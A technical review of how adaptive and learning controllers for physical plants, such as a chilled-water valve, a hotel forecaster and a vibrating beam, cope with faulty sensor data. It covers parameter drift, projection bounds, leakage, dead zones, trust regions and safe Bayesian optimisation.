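Taking the median of successive readings can also delay a controller's response. Saad Saoud (2026), in *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing of a Closed-Loop Smart-Building Digital Twin*, simulated a controller that increases ventilation when carbon dioxide reaches 1,000 parts per million. With ordinary sensor errors, 2.59% of its decisions differed from those based on the true level. Using the median of the last three readings raised this to 6.31%, because readings came only every 15 minutes and the median lagged behind the true level. Checking for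 out-of-range values and sudden jumps made almost no difference, even when the drift was four times as large and a fifth of the readings were missing.

The wrong decisions did little harm, partly because most occurred near the threshold and those in opposite directions tended to cancel. But the simulated drift wandered in both directions, and Saad Saoud expects a constant offset to be more damaging. The controller also did not learn, so its errors could not accumulate in a policy.

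Because a median can lag behind the latest reading, a learning controller may also pair it with the wrong command. Suppose the valve opening moves from 0.5 to 0.6 and the last three temperature drops are 5, 5 and 6 °C. The median is 5, and dividing it by the new opening gives E = 8.3 instead of the correct 10. The controller can avoid this by dividing each drop by the opening that produced it before taking the median.

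### Five gates in a hotel

Some faulty readings will pass every check, so a designer may also limit how much the learner changes after each cycle. The hotel system described by Ali and colleagues combines this limit with several of the checks above. Besides the valve policy, it has a small neural network, called the forecaster, that predicts the temperature at each air unit five minutes ahead. The forecaster learns from every new reading, after the data pass through five "gates".

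| Gate | What it does |
|---|---|
| Missing reading | Fills gaps; replaces a missing target with the last forecast, which makes the error zero |
| Range | Moves an implausible temperature to the nearest plausible value, and limits other readings to a band around their running average |
| Tensor (the array of numbers that enters the network) | Replaces infinite or undefined numbers with zero |
| Learning | Skips the update if the error or gradient is infinite or undefined; limits the gradient's overall length to 1 |
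| Lifecycle | Prevents overlapping updates, saves the model safely and refuses to load one with the wrong structure |

The missing-reading, tensor and lifecycle gates mostly guard against gaps in the data and software failures. The range gate and the limit on the gradient protect the learner from readings that are present and finite but wrong.

A large forecast error normally produces a large gradient, which changes the network's weights a lot. The learning gate shrinks any gradient longer than 1 to a length of 1. The optimiser, the program that turns gradients into weight changes, then scales each change to roughly the learning rate. Ali and colleagues argue that one corrupt cycle can therefore move each weight by no more than the learning rate, however large the error. The next genuine reading pushes the weight back, and the disturbance fades over the following cycles.

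A fixed limit exists, but it may be larger than that. Their optimiser is similar to Adam, which keeps running averages of past gradients. With Adam's usual settings, a large gradient after a long run of very small ones can move a weight by about 3.2 times the learning rate in one step. The running average then keeps moving the weight in the same direction, for a total of up to about 32 times the learning rate if later readings don't oppose it.

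Ali and colleagues also say that a corrupt reading doesn't change the forecaster's memory. This seems true only of readings that a gate has replaced. For each sensor and each five-minute slot of the day, the memory stores a running average in which the newest reading counts for half. A wrong but plausible reading would therefore make up half of the stored value, then a quarter after the next day's reading. The forecaster uses this value when that sensor's reading is missing.

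The larger weakness is that the argument covers only one bad cycle. As with the update limit in Stream-X, a sensor offset can push a weight the same way every cycle until the forecaster fits the faulty readings, because there are no correct readings to push it back. A tighter limit delays this, but it equally delays learning from a real change in the plant.

### Eighteen months of readings

Ali and colleagues tested the forecaster by replaying one hotel's readings from September 2024 to March 2026 through the production software as if they were arriving live. The table gives the average size of the forecast error for the whole period, and for its last three months with a tuned and already trained network.

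| Type of unit | Eighteen months | Last three months |
|---|---|---|
| Air-handling units | 0.38 °C | 0.37 °C |
| Fresh-air units | 0.45 °C | 0.39 °C |
| Fan-coil units | 0.16 °C | 0.11 °C |

The forecaster started from random weights and ran through every season without retraining. This is good evidence that it remains stable, but weaker evidence that it forecasts accurately, because indoor temperatures usually change little in five minutes and repeating the last reading might do nearly as well.

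There is little evidence on faults. The paper describes three one-cycle spikes, of 5.1, 3.7 and 3.3 °C. The errors in the next cycle were 0.48, 6.5 and 0.45 °C, and the forecasts settled within one, five and nine cycles with no lasting offset. Ali and colleagues attribute the 6.5 °C error to a genuinely noisy period. These results fit the argument about a single bad cycle but don't test a lasting fault. The accuracy figures could not reveal one either, because they are based on comparing the forecasts with readings from the same sensors used to train the forecaster. If a thermometer drifted and the forecasts followed it, the measured error would stay small.

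The test also had no feedback from the learner to the building. The forecaster learned from real readings, but its mistakes could not affect later ones. The valve policy would create that feedback, but it has so far run only in shadow mode and does not yet use the forecasts. The evidence therefore does not show whether the gates would protect a learner that controls the valves.

The shadow trial revealed that the fans in the fan-coil units were off in 23% of cycles, although the historical records had treated them as always on. When the fan is off, opening the valve barely changes the room's temperature. A learner without the fan's status could therefore wrongly infer that the valve itself has little effect, even from accurate temperature readings. The energy meter also needed repair, so the team could not yet judge the policy's energy use.

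### Dead zones

A *dead zone* stops learning while the prediction error is within the noise level. If e is the error and d the width of the dead zone, the learner replaces e with

- e − d, if e is greater than d
- 0, if e lies between −d and d
- e + d, if e is less than −d

A dead zone is a remedy for bursting because it stops noise from moving the estimates while the plant runs steadily. Tsakalis (1997), in *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms*, explains that if the plant does not change and the dead zone's threshold d exceeds the largest disturbance, the prediction error eventually stays within d. In Tsakalis's simulation, with disturbances of up to 0.5 and a dead zone of 0.6, the bursts shrank considerably, but the average error grew because the learner had stopped correcting small mistakes.

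Tsakalis also proves that the guarantee fails if the plant itself slowly changes. While the commands are steady, the plant's true parameters can move without affecting the readings, so the error stays inside the dead zone. When the commands change, the accumulated difference between the true and estimated parameters causes a burst of error. This is a serious limitation because a changing plant is the main reason to keep learning.

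A dead zone of 1 °C would protect the valve controller from the 1 °C offset. If E starts at 10, the reading of 6 °C is 1 °C from the prediction, so E stays at 10 and the air cools by 5 °C. But if dirt reduces the coil's strength from 10 to 8, the sensor correctly reads 4 °C, which is also 1 °C from the prediction. E again stays at 10, and the equipment overheats.

### A fault or the most useful reading of the day?

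A dead zone discards small prediction errors and learns from large ones, while an outlier filter does the opposite. Both are reasonable, because the learner gains little from small errors, and a large error may come from a broken sensor or from a change the model has missed.

After its initial exploration, the Google data-centre controller described by Lazic and colleagues learned only from readings more than two standard deviations from its prediction, so that steady data would not swamp the model. If the noise is normally distributed, about one ordinary reading in 22 exceeds this threshold by chance, so even with healthy sensors the rule selects the noisiest readings. An outlier filter with the same threshold would reject exactly the readings the rule selects, so a controller that used both would stop learning.

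Rejecting readings with large errors can be dangerous in the valve example. Suppose a pump fails and the coil's strength halves from 10 to 5. At an opening of 0.5, the air cools by 2.5 °C, 2.5 °C less than predicted. Without screening, the controller would calculate E = 5, open the valve fully and restore the cooling in the next cycle. A filter that rejects errors above 2 °C discards this reading and every one after it, so the valve stays at 0.5 while the equipment overheats.

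A designer could use two thresholds and learn only from errors between 2 and 4 °C. The controller would then respond to the failed pump and reject the 25 °C spike. But it would also learn from a faulty reading 3 °C too high and reject the correct readings after a total loss of chilled water, which are 5 °C below the prediction. Real changes and faults overlap in size, so no pair of thresholds separates them.

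An error's duration is more informative than its size. A spike disappears in the next cycle, while a failed pump keeps producing low readings. *ARCADE* (Yadav, Das and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference to let robots ignore brief disturbances but relearn after lasting changes. The software estimates from incoming data whether the robot still behaves as before. If so, it adds the new data to the old. If a lasting change is more likely, it reduces the weight of the old data so that the model can adapt quickly.

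If the valve controller waits for five consistent readings to confirm a change, at one reading every five minutes, the equipment spends about 25 minutes with half its cooling. Waiting also doesn't distinguish a sensor offset from a real change, because both persist. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) describes an earlier approach in which the learner uses only data from after the change to train a new model and policy from scratch when none of its existing models predicts well. If the change was a sensor fault, all of that data would be faulty.

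### How the loss grows with the amount of bad data

Theorists have worked out how much damage corrupted data must do even to a well-designed learner. They measure the *regret*, which is the total reward that the learner loses compared with the best policy. Ye, He and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption*, give a method whose regret after T trial runs grows roughly as

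√T + C

where C is the total amount of corruption over all the runs. They leave out constants and slowly growing factors. They also prove that no method can avoid a loss proportional to C in the worst case.

Dividing by T gives an average loss per run of about 1/√T + C/T. If a loose wire corrupts ten runs before a technician fixes it, C stops growing and C/T shrinks towards zero. If a fault corrupts every run equally, C grows in proportion to T, so C/T stays constant and more data reduces only the first term. A range check or an update limit can reduce the harm from each bad reading, but the total still grows for as long as the fault lasts. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) finds the same in a simpler problem where actions have no delayed effects. Clipping the readings there limits the corruption in each round, but the guarantee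 still depends on the total.

Ye and colleagues' result does not transfer directly to a broken sensor. In their model, corruption changes what the plant does next, as a push changes a robot's motion, and the learner observes the outcome correctly. A faulty thermometer misreports the temperature without changing it. Their method also gives less weight to data from unfamiliar situations, where corruption can do more harm, so it learns more slowly from the readings that exploration is meant to collect.

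Some current guarantees are weaker for learning from a fixed set of records. In *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness* (2025), part of the possible loss shrinks as records are added, but another part depends on the square root of the corrupted share and does not shrink. If 1% of the records are corrupted, the square root is 0.1, ten times the share itself. The guarantee in *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) contains the same square root. That paper notes that the established lower bounds grow only in proportion to the corrupted share and assume records that cover all relevant situations. It is not known whether the larger loss is unavoidable with records that cover fewer of them.

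### Tracing a failure back to its data

If screening fails, an engineer may still be able to find the bad data after an accident. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *IF-CPS*, adapt a tool called an *influence function*, which estimates how a trained network would change if one training example counted slightly more. For an example z and a measure of failure Q, such as how far a temperature went beyond its limit, the influence is

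−∇Q · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(z)

Here ∇ℓ(z) is the gradient of the training error on that example, and ∇Q shows how the failure depends on the network's weights. H describes how sharply the total training error curves around the trained weights, and its inverse converts the example's gradient into an estimated change in the weights. A high positive value means the example made the failure worse. Computing this value avoids retraining the network for each suspect example.

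Li and colleagues combined three scores to rank demonstrations. The first measures a demonstration's effect on safety violations, the second gives more weight to errors early in a run, and the third accounts for how the plant amplifies an error over time. In each of six simulated tasks, they made 5–20% of 100 expert demonstrations faulty, then trained small networks to copy the full set. In a building-temperature task with 10% faulty, the combined score ranked a faulty demonstration above a good one 92% of the time. At the other fault rates the figure was 73%. The standard influence function scored 50% at the 10% fault rate, which is no better than guessing.

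In a test on the same task with 20 faulty demonstrations, the method ranked 15 of them among the most suspicious 30% of all demonstrations. Removing that 30% would leave 70 demonstrations, 5 of them faulty, but would also discard 15 good ones. Each result comes from only three repetitions, and in some tasks the scores varied widely between them.

An engineer can also use the method only after noticing a failure. If the valve's sensor has an offset, the record shows a drop of 5 °C while the equipment overheats, so the engineer has to learn about the overheating from another source. Li and colleagues also worked with fixed demonstrations, whereas in online learning a bad reading changes the next commands and therefore the data that follow. Deleting the original reading does not undo all of those effects.

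## What do bounds on policy parameters guarantee?

Some wrong readings pass every screen and lead the learner to move its policy parameters in the wrong direction. A parameter bound limits how far the parameters can move. Because it applies to the parameters themselves, it works without anyone identifying the wrong readings. Engineers introduced such bounds largely to stop *parameter drift*, in which the parameters keep changing slowly even though the plant stays the same. Drift is hard to notice because the output can stay near its target until the control loop fails, as it can before a burst.

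### A gain that grows until the loop fails

Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, gave the best-known example of drift. The output y of their simulated plant responds to a quantity v according to

dy/dt = −y + 2v

and v follows the controller's command u with a short lag:

d²v/dt² + 30 · dv/dt + 229v = 229u

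After u changes, v catches up within about a third of a second, while y takes several seconds to settle. The controller's designer ignores this lag and assumes that v equals u. Engineers call neglected behaviour like this *unmodelled dynamics*, and every physical plant has some.

The controller has two adjustable gains, k and m. It computes u = m·r − k·y, where r is the target signal, and adjusts the gains to make the plant behave like a reference system with output y_m. If e is the error y − y_m, the learning rule is

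dk/dt = y · e and dm/dt = −r · e

Without the lag, the right values would be k = 1 and m = 1.5. Any positive k would keep the loop stable, and a larger k would only make y settle faster. With the lag, strong corrections arrive too late and overshoot. Once k passes about 17, each swing is larger than the last.

Rohrs and colleagues held the target at 2 and added a small disturbance to the output, a sine wave of amplitude 0.5 at about 1.3 cycles per second. The controller reads y plus the disturbance, so the disturbance affects learning just as a sensor error would. The output seemed to settle into a steady oscillation, but k kept growing, and the loop became unstable within about ten minutes.

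The drift comes from the learning rule. The measured output is y_m + e, so k changes at the rate y_m·e + e². Adjustments to m keep the average of e at zero, so the first term averages to zero. The second term is never negative, so it pushes k upward. If e swings by 0.5 in each direction, the average of e² is 0.125, and k rises by 1 every eight seconds. Halving the disturbance makes the drift about four times slower but doesn't stop it.

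A constant offset has the same effect. In another simulation, the target was 0 and the offset was 3. Feedback can reduce the measured output only to 3/(1 + 2k), which is never zero, so k keeps rising at a rate of 9/(1 + 2k)². By this formula, k passes 17 after about 13 minutes, and the simulated loop became unstable within 19 minutes. With suitable fixed gains, the same offset would only have held the output at the wrong level.

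The loop can also fail before the gains have drifted far. When the target varied at about 2.6 cycles per second, a frequency at which the plant's response is exactly opposite to the command, the loop became unstable within 20 seconds. A fixed controller with the same gains would have been stable. At half that frequency, the learning rule settled.

### Did the example condemn adaptive control?

Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in an earlier report with the same title, concluded that the algorithms they studied were unfit for practical use because the physical system would eventually become unstable. The 1985 version limits this conclusion to the algorithms as published, and allows their use where a backup controller or another "safety net" can guarantee stability.

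Anderson, whose 2005 review covers several such failures, replied that a conclusion against all adaptive control did not follow. Mathematical work from the time of the dispute supports him. In *On a stability criterion for continuous slow adaptation*, Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985) worked out which signals cause drift when learning is slow and the plant is already stable. The learner's corrections have the right sign on average at frequencies where the plant responds nearly in step with the command, and the wrong sign at frequencies where the response lags too far behind. The parameters converge if the first group of frequencies carries more of the signal's energy, after weighting by the plant's response, and drift if the second group does.

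Kokotovic and colleagues note that, by this criterion, drift is possible at an arbitrarily low learning rate, and also with persistently exciting commands if the excitation is at the wrong frequencies. In a commentary printed with the paper by Rohrs and colleagues, Karl Johan Åström suggested monitoring the excitation and, when it is poor, adding test signals or stopping adaptation, following the rule "don't fit a model to bad data." Bounding the parameters doesn't require test signals, which are a form of exploration and carry its risks.

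### Fixed limits and projection

The simplest bound on a parameter is a pair of fixed limits. If an update takes the parameter outside them, the software resets it to the nearest allowed value, a step called *projection*. With several parameters, the allowed values form a region, and the software moves the parameters to the nearest point in it.

Controllers that adapt continuously often use a smoother version. Lavretsky, Gibson and Annaswamy (2011), in *Projection Operator in Adaptive Systems*, define an inner region, where learning proceeds normally, and an outer region that the parameters can never leave. A function f rises from 0 at the inner boundary to 1 at the outer one. Between the two, if the learning rule proposes a change q with an outward part, the software replaces it with

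q − f · (n · q) n

where n is a vector of length 1 pointing straight outwards. This removes a growing share of the outward movement and leaves the sideways movement alone. At the outer boundary, no outward movement remains.

Changing a learning rule could easily invalidate the proof that it is stable, but projection doesn't. The usual proof uses a *Lyapunov function*, a quantity that measures how far the system is from its ideal state and never increases. For the plant above, without the lag or any disturbance, and with m fixed at its correct value, a suitable function is

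V = e² + 2(k − 1)²

The error changes at the rate −3e − 2(k − 1)y, and k changes at the rate y·e. In the rate of change of V, the terms containing (k − 1)·y·e cancel, which leaves

dV/dt = −6e²

So V can only fall or stay constant. Projection subtracts p from the rate at which k changes, which adds −4(k − 1)p to dV/dt. At the upper limit, k is above its true value of 1 and p is positive, so the added term is negative. At the lower limit, k − 1 and p are both negative, so the term is again negative. V therefore falls at least as fast as it would without projection.

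A region is *convex* if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Moving a point to the nearest place in a convex region never takes it further from any point in that region, including the true parameters. *Contraction Theory for Nonlinear Stability Analysis and Learning-based Control* (2021) uses this property in a stability proof for mechanical systems such as robot arms.

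Projection can increase the error if either condition fails. Suppose the allowed values of the valve's parameter E were 4–6 and 9–11, which is not a convex set, and the true value was 10. Projection would move an estimate of 7 to 6, further from the true value. If the true value is outside the allowed set, projection can make even a perfect estimate wrong.

The proof also shows why k drifts. If a disturbance D acts on the plant, dV/dt becomes −6e² + 2eD, which is positive when e is small and has the same sign as D. This expression has no term that pulls k back when it is far from 1. Projection doesn't remove the disturbance, but it stops k at the limit.

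### Life at the limit

Projection kept the loop stable in a later simulation that included the lag. *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues, 2013) proves that the output stays bounded for any bounded target signal if the limit on k meets two main conditions. The limit must be large enough to include the right gain for every plant the engineer might face, and small enough that the loop, including the lag, is stable when k is held at the limit.

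In the example by Rohrs and colleagues, the second condition requires the limit on k to be below about 17.0. Hussain and colleagues chose 16.7 and adapted only k. With the target varying at 2.6 cycles per second, k rose for 23 minutes, reached its limit and stayed there. When they removed the limit, the loop became unstable.

Control can be poor even when the output stays bounded. With k at 16.7, the plant's equations imply that an oscillation takes about 11 seconds to shrink by half, compared with about an eighth of a second at the correct gain of 1. With a constant target of 10, k repeatedly entered and left the zone near the limit in a limit cycle. In another run, a one-second pulse in the target left k in that zone permanently, because the output and the error faded after the target returned to zero and the controller had no signal left to learn from.

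The X-15's adaptive gain also had a maximum, and the system was known to oscillate near it. A limit keeps a parameter finite, but someone still has to check how the plant behaves at the limit.

### The valve with limits

An offset of +5 °C makes the cooling valve's parameter drift without end. Because u = 5/E, the update becomes

new E = (10u + 5)/u = 10 + 5/u = E + 10

As E rises from 10 to 20 to 30, the valve closes from 0.5 to 0.25 to 0.17. After nine updates, E is 100 and the air cools by only 0.5 °C. The sensor then reads 5.5 °C, and every further update brings the reading closer to the target of 5 °C.

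Suppose an engineer limits E to between 9 and 11. The first bad update sets E to 20, and projection reduces it to 11. The valve opens by 5/11, or about 0.45, and the air cools by about 4.5 °C. This is below the target but above the 4.3 °C the equipment needs. Later updates also end at 11. The same limit would have prevented the overheating caused by the smaller offset of 1 °C.

Limits also shorten the after-effects of a fault. With a learning rate of 0.1, the 5 °C offset raises E by 1 per cycle, so without an upper limit E would reach 110 in 100 cycles. The equipment would then keep overheating for another 40 cycles after a repair, whereas with the limit it never overheats.

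Now suppose the sensor works but fouling halves the coil's strength from 10 to 5. The data correctly give E = 5, which would open the valve fully and cool the air by the required 5 °C. Projection returns E to 9, so the valve opens only to about 0.56 and the air cools by about 2.8 °C. The sensor measures the shortfall accurately in every cycle, but the controller can't correct it because projection keeps E at 9.

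Wider limits would solve this problem but weaken the protection against a bad sensor. Suppose the coil's strength can vary between a low value L and a high value H, and the limits allow both. In the worst case, the true strength is L while a fault holds E at H, and the air cools by 5L/H. This exceeds 4.3 °C only if L is more than 86% of H. Even the range of 9 to 11 is too wide, because a coil with a strength of 9 would cool the air by only 4.1 °C if E were stuck at 11. If a coil can lose more than 14% of its strength between cleanings, limits that allow for the full change cannot guarantee safe cooling when the sensor fails.

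An estimate that stays at its limit is a useful alarm, but it doesn't show how large the offset is. Offsets of 1 °C and 5 °C both leave E at 11, so the software should also record the value before projection.

### Leakage

Instead of a hard limit, the learning rule can include a constant pull towards a nominal value θ₀:

dθ/dt = (the usual learning term) − σ(θ − θ₀)

Control engineers call this *leakage* or *sigma modification*, after the constant σ that sets its strength. *Scalability Concept for Predictable Closed-Loop Response of Adaptive Controllers* (2014) describes the common version, in which θ₀ is zero. The pull grows with the distance from θ₀, so it eventually balances a bounded disturbance.

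In the example with a constant offset of 3, k stops growing when σk equals 9/(1 + 2k)². With σ = 0.01, k settles at about 5.8 and the loop stays stable. With σ = 0.0001, k would stop growing only at about 28, and the loop would fail before k got that high. Choosing the leakage strength σ therefore requires knowledge of the plant and the likely disturbance, just as choosing a limit on k does.

*Deadzone-Adapted Disturbance Suppression Control for Strict-Feedback Systems* (2024) shows why designers accept this extra setting. In its simulation, a controller without leakage regulated the output very well under a persistent disturbance, but its parameters grew without bound. Monitoring the output alone would not have revealed this growth.

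Leakage distorts learning even when the system is working normally, because the pull toward θ₀ keeps the parameter from settling at the best value if that value differs from θ₀. *Global Stability Notions to Enhance the Rigor and Robustness of Adaptive Control* (2024) states that the resulting output error depends on the unknown parameter, so the designer can't control it in advance. A variant called *e-modification* makes the pull proportional to the size of the error, so it fades as control improves.

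Another variant applies leakage only when the parameters leave a known convex set. *Regret Analysis* (2025) proves that the estimates then stay bounded in a regression problem with bounded disturbances. It also notes that the leakage term arises from L2 regularisation, a common machine-learning method that penalises the sum of the squared weights. A neural-network policy trained this way therefore already has some leakage.

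### Stopping when the result is good enough

Drift also occurs in real hardware. In *Performance-based Adaptation Termination for Preventing Parameter Drift in Adaptive Vibration Suppression*, Paredes Salazar and Goel (2026) clamped a half-metre aluminium beam in a vise and shook it 20 times a second. An adaptive controller drove a second shaker to counter the vibration. It succeeded, but its 30 parameters kept changing until the vibration returned.

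Paredes Salazar and Goel object to projection because suitable bounds may be hard to determine. They also reject a plain dead zone, since a vibrating beam passes through zero error in every cycle. Their software instead tracks a running average z of the vibration's size:

new z = √(γ · z² + (1 − γ) · (latest displacement)²)

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how long past readings count. While z is below 0.05 mm, the parameters stay frozen. In the experiment, this preserved the good result. Learning resumes if z rises again, so the controller can still react to a change in the beam.

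The rule relies entirely on the displacement sensor. The software filters out any constant part of the signal, so a sensor stuck at one value would give the same reading as a still beam, and learning would stop however hard the beam was shaking.

### Limits on each update

A third kind of bound limits how much one update can change the policy. The simplest version limits the change in each weight, as Stream-X does. But a small change in one weight may alter a neural network's behaviour much more than a large change in another, so a *trust region* in reinforcement learning can limit the change in behaviour instead.

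One common measure of that change is the *KL divergence*, which compares the probabilities that the old and new policies assign to each action. If a policy chooses valve openings from a normal distribution with a fixed spread s, the divergence is

(change in the average opening)² / (2s²)

With a spread of 0.05 and a limit of 0.01, the average opening can move by about 0.007 per update. It would take ten updates of bad data to move it from 0.5 to 0.43, where the equipment begins to overheat. That may be enough time for somebody to notice a fault, but as with Stream-X, a fault that nobody notices will eventually affect the policy.

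A second gap is that the limit usually applies to an average over many situations. If one situation in a thousand accounts for all the allowed divergence, the divergence there can reach 10, and the valve opening can change by 0.22 in a single update. The policy could then fail on the hottest day even though it barely changes on most days. *Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection* (Cao, Borrelli and Joa, 2025) makes a related criticism, that TRPO and PPO, two widely used methods that restrict updates, typically don't ensure that each run is safe during training.

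The table gives the temperature drop the valve eventually reaches with each kind of bound. Leakage of 10% means each new estimate is a weighted average, with 90% of the weight on the value from the data and 10% on the nominal value of 10.

| Bound on E | Sensor reads 5 °C too high | Coil at half strength, sensor correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | Falls towards 0 °C | 5.0 °C |
| Limits of 9 and 11 | 4.5 °C | 2.8 °C |
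| Leakage of 10% | 0.5 °C | 4.5 °C |
| Leakage of 50% | 2.5 °C | 3.3 °C |
| Leakage of 90% | 4.5 °C | 2.6 °C |
| Change of at most 0.1 per update | Falls towards 0 °C, but slowly | 5.0 °C, after 50 updates |

None of the options in the table keeps the equipment safe in both cases. A bound sets in advance how far the data can move the policy parameters, but the controller has only one sensor, and the bound doesn't show whether the sensor or the coil has changed.

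### Safe ranges, unsafe combinations

With several parameters, a separate range for each may not be enough. In the version of the valve where the air responds gradually, the controller estimates the strength b̂ and the fading rate â, whose true values are 5 and 0.5. Limits of 20% either side allow b̂ from 4 to 6 and â from 0.4 to 0.6. The temperature drop settles at

5 / (1 + b̂/10 − â)

If both estimates are 20% too high, the errors cancel and the drop is exactly 5 °C. If b̂ is 6 and â is 0.4, the drop is only 4.2 °C and the equipment overheats, even though each estimate is within its range.

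A joint limit that keeps b̂ − 10â at or below about 1.6 would exclude that combination. It cuts a corner off the allowed region but leaves the region convex, so projection still works. But the limit depends on the true ratio of b to a, which changes as the coil fouls.

### Safe sets for neural networks

Nobody can write down such a rule for the weights of a large network by inspection. The set of safe weights is also not convex. Suppose a valve opening is the product of two weights. The pairs (0.1, 5) and (5, 0.1) both give the correct opening of 0.5, but their midpoint, (2.55, 2.55), gives 6.5, which would drive the valve fully open. The argument that preserved the stability proof requires a convex set, so it no longer applies.

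Cao and Borrelli (2026), in *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*, point out that the safe weights generally don't form a convex set, even if the safe actions in each situation do. Unsafe weights may have several nearest safe points, and finding one is hard. The weights also affect actions in many situations, so correcting the action in one can change the action in another.

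A larger network doesn't necessarily make stability easier to guarantee. *Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2026) proves that a class of adaptive controllers stays stable as long as the unmodelled dynamics are below a threshold. A deeper or wider network can reduce the unmodelled dynamics by modelling the plant more closely, but it can also lower the threshold by making the controller more sensitive. Which effect is larger is still an open question.

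Cao, Borrelli and Joa handle the difficult shape by working in small steps. They start with a simple controller that is already known to be safe and add a neural network whose output is initially zero. After each proposed update, they run the new policy through a set of test scenarios and calculate a safety measure g, which must not be positive. If Δ is the change in the weights, they look for the one closest to the proposal that satisfies

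g + (slope of g) · Δ + (ℓ/2)|Δ|² ≤ 0

The constant ℓ allows for the curvature of g. The software then tests the corrected policy again and, if the policy fails, increases ℓ and tries a more cautious step. Each update starts from a safe policy and replaces it only with one that passes the test, so the whole sequence is safe if the tests are accurate.

In a simulation, the learner controlled a moving mass while imitating a deliberately harmful expert. The learned policy moved towards the expert's behaviour but could still stabilise the mass from the states that the original controller could handle. The expert failed in many of those states. The experiment resembles learning from bad data, except that the safety tests were correct.

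The valve example shows how much depends on which sensor measures g. Let g be 4.3 °C minus the temperature drop, and let ℓ be 0.1. With the faulty sensor's 5 °C offset, the data indicate that E should be raised from 10 to 20. If g comes from a second, accurate thermometer, the method allows an increase of only about 1.2, and the air still cools by more than 4.4 °C. If g comes from the faulty sensor, the method allows an increase of 6.8, and the air cools by only 3.0 °C, but the test shows a drop of 8 °C and therefore a large safety margin.

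Cao and colleagues also acknowledge that ℓ is difficult to calculate for a neural network, and that the method is conservative because it can't find new directions for improvement. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) looks for a direction that both improves performance and reduces risk, then limits the step so that curvature doesn't cancel the gain. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) reduces any constraint violation at each update, so the policy approaches the safe set even if it starts outside. Its proof requires smoothness conditions that hold if the parameters stay within a bounded region, so an ordinary bound on the parameters is still useful.

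Other methods project the actions rather than the weights. Cao and Borrelli alternate ordinary training steps with steps that pull the network's actions towards the nearest safe ones. On a simulated racing task, the share of runs that broke a constraint fell from 15% to 1%, with no loss of speed. The assumptions of their analysis did not hold in racing, so the analysis does not guarantee this result. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds the projection into the policy's output, including during operation. Given a suitable backup policy and a valid model, the output is safe whatever the network's weights are.

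Few of these guarantees include an explicit term for sensor error. Zheng and Mei (2025), in *Learning Dynamics under Environmental Constraints via Measurement-Induced Bundle Structures*, do provide one. Their learner projects each policy update onto a set of safe policies, and the probability of staying safe is at least

1 − exp(−c/δ²)

where δ is the largest possible measurement error and c depends on the system. If this gives 99.99% for some sensor, doubling δ reduces the guaranteed figure to 90%. An engineer has to choose δ before the sensor fails, and the guarantee doesn't cover an error larger than that.

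## Can the safe range of parameters be found by experiment?

A parameter bound protects the plant only if someone knows beforehand where control becomes unsafe. *Safe Bayesian optimisation* needs less initial knowledge. An engineer specifies a few safe parameters, perhaps only one, and the learner expands this *safe set* by trial, testing only parameters that earlier results indicate are safe. In the best-known method, SafeOpt (Sui and colleagues, 2015), a parameter is safe if the plant performs well enough with it. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) extended the method to safety limits separate from performance.

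Suppose the operator of the cooling valve wants to use as little chilled water as possible. The policy parameter is now the opening u, and the learner searches for the smallest opening that still cools the air by 4.3 °C. The safety margin g(u) is the true temperature drop minus 4.3 °C, and it must not be negative. The smallest safe opening is 0.43, but at the start only 0.5 is known to be safe. In each trial, the learner holds the valve at one opening for 25 cycles and averages the readings, which leaves noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 °C in the average.

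### How SafeOpt widens the safe set

SafeOpt describes the safety margin with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that gives an estimate and a standard deviation for every parameter, including those the learner has not tried. The model assumes that similar parameters give similar results. Suppose that before any trial it expects a margin of 0 °C, give or take 1 °C. After one trial at opening a, with a measured margin y, its prediction for another opening a′ is

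estimate = k · y / 1.04

variance = 1 − k² / 1.04

The 1.04 is the model's initial variance of 1 plus the noise variance of 0.04. The number k is the assumed correlation between the results at a and a′. It is 1 if a and a′ are the same opening and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Berkenkamp and colleagues used k = (1 + √3·r) · exp(−√3·r), where r is the distance between the parameters divided by a length the engineer chooses.

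With a length of 0.2 and a measured margin of 0.7 °C at an opening of 0.5, the model estimates the margin there as 0.67 ± 0.39 °C (two standard deviations). At an opening of 0.46, it estimates 0.64 ± 0.72 °C. The margin at 0.46 could be negative, so the learner is not yet allowed to try that opening.

SafeOpt certifies a new parameter a′ if some parameter a in the safe set satisfies

ℓ(a) − L · |a − a′| ≥ 0

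where ℓ(a) is the lower end of the interval at a, and L is a limit on how fast the margin can change. For the valve, L could be 12 °C per unit of opening, a little above the true 10. The lower end at 0.5 is 0.28 °C, so the rule certifies openings within 0.28/12, or about 0.023, and the safe set now reaches down to 0.477. If the plant has several safety limits, a parameter must pass this test for each one.

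The learner then chooses its next trial from two groups of safe parameters. One group contains every parameter that might still perform best. The other contains each parameter where a margin at the top of its interval would show at least one new parameter to be safe. The learner tries the parameter with the most uncertain result across both groups. Early trials therefore tend to lie at the edge of the safe set, and later ones alternate between widening the set and improving performance. The valve moves towards 0.43 in smaller and smaller steps as the margin shrinks. SafeOpt cannot cross an unsafe gap, so the learner never finds a better range of parameters on the other side.

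### What the guarantee assumes

Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that every trial is safe with a probability that the engineer chooses, such as 99%. They also prove that the learner gets close to the best performance it can safely reach after a finite number of trials. The starting parameters must really be safe. The noise must average to zero, and large errors must be at least as rare as in a normal distribution of known spread. The engineer must also know a limit on the irregularity of the safety function, expressed as its *RKHS norm*. (RKHS stands for reproducing kernel Hilbert space, the family of functions that the correlation formula can build.)

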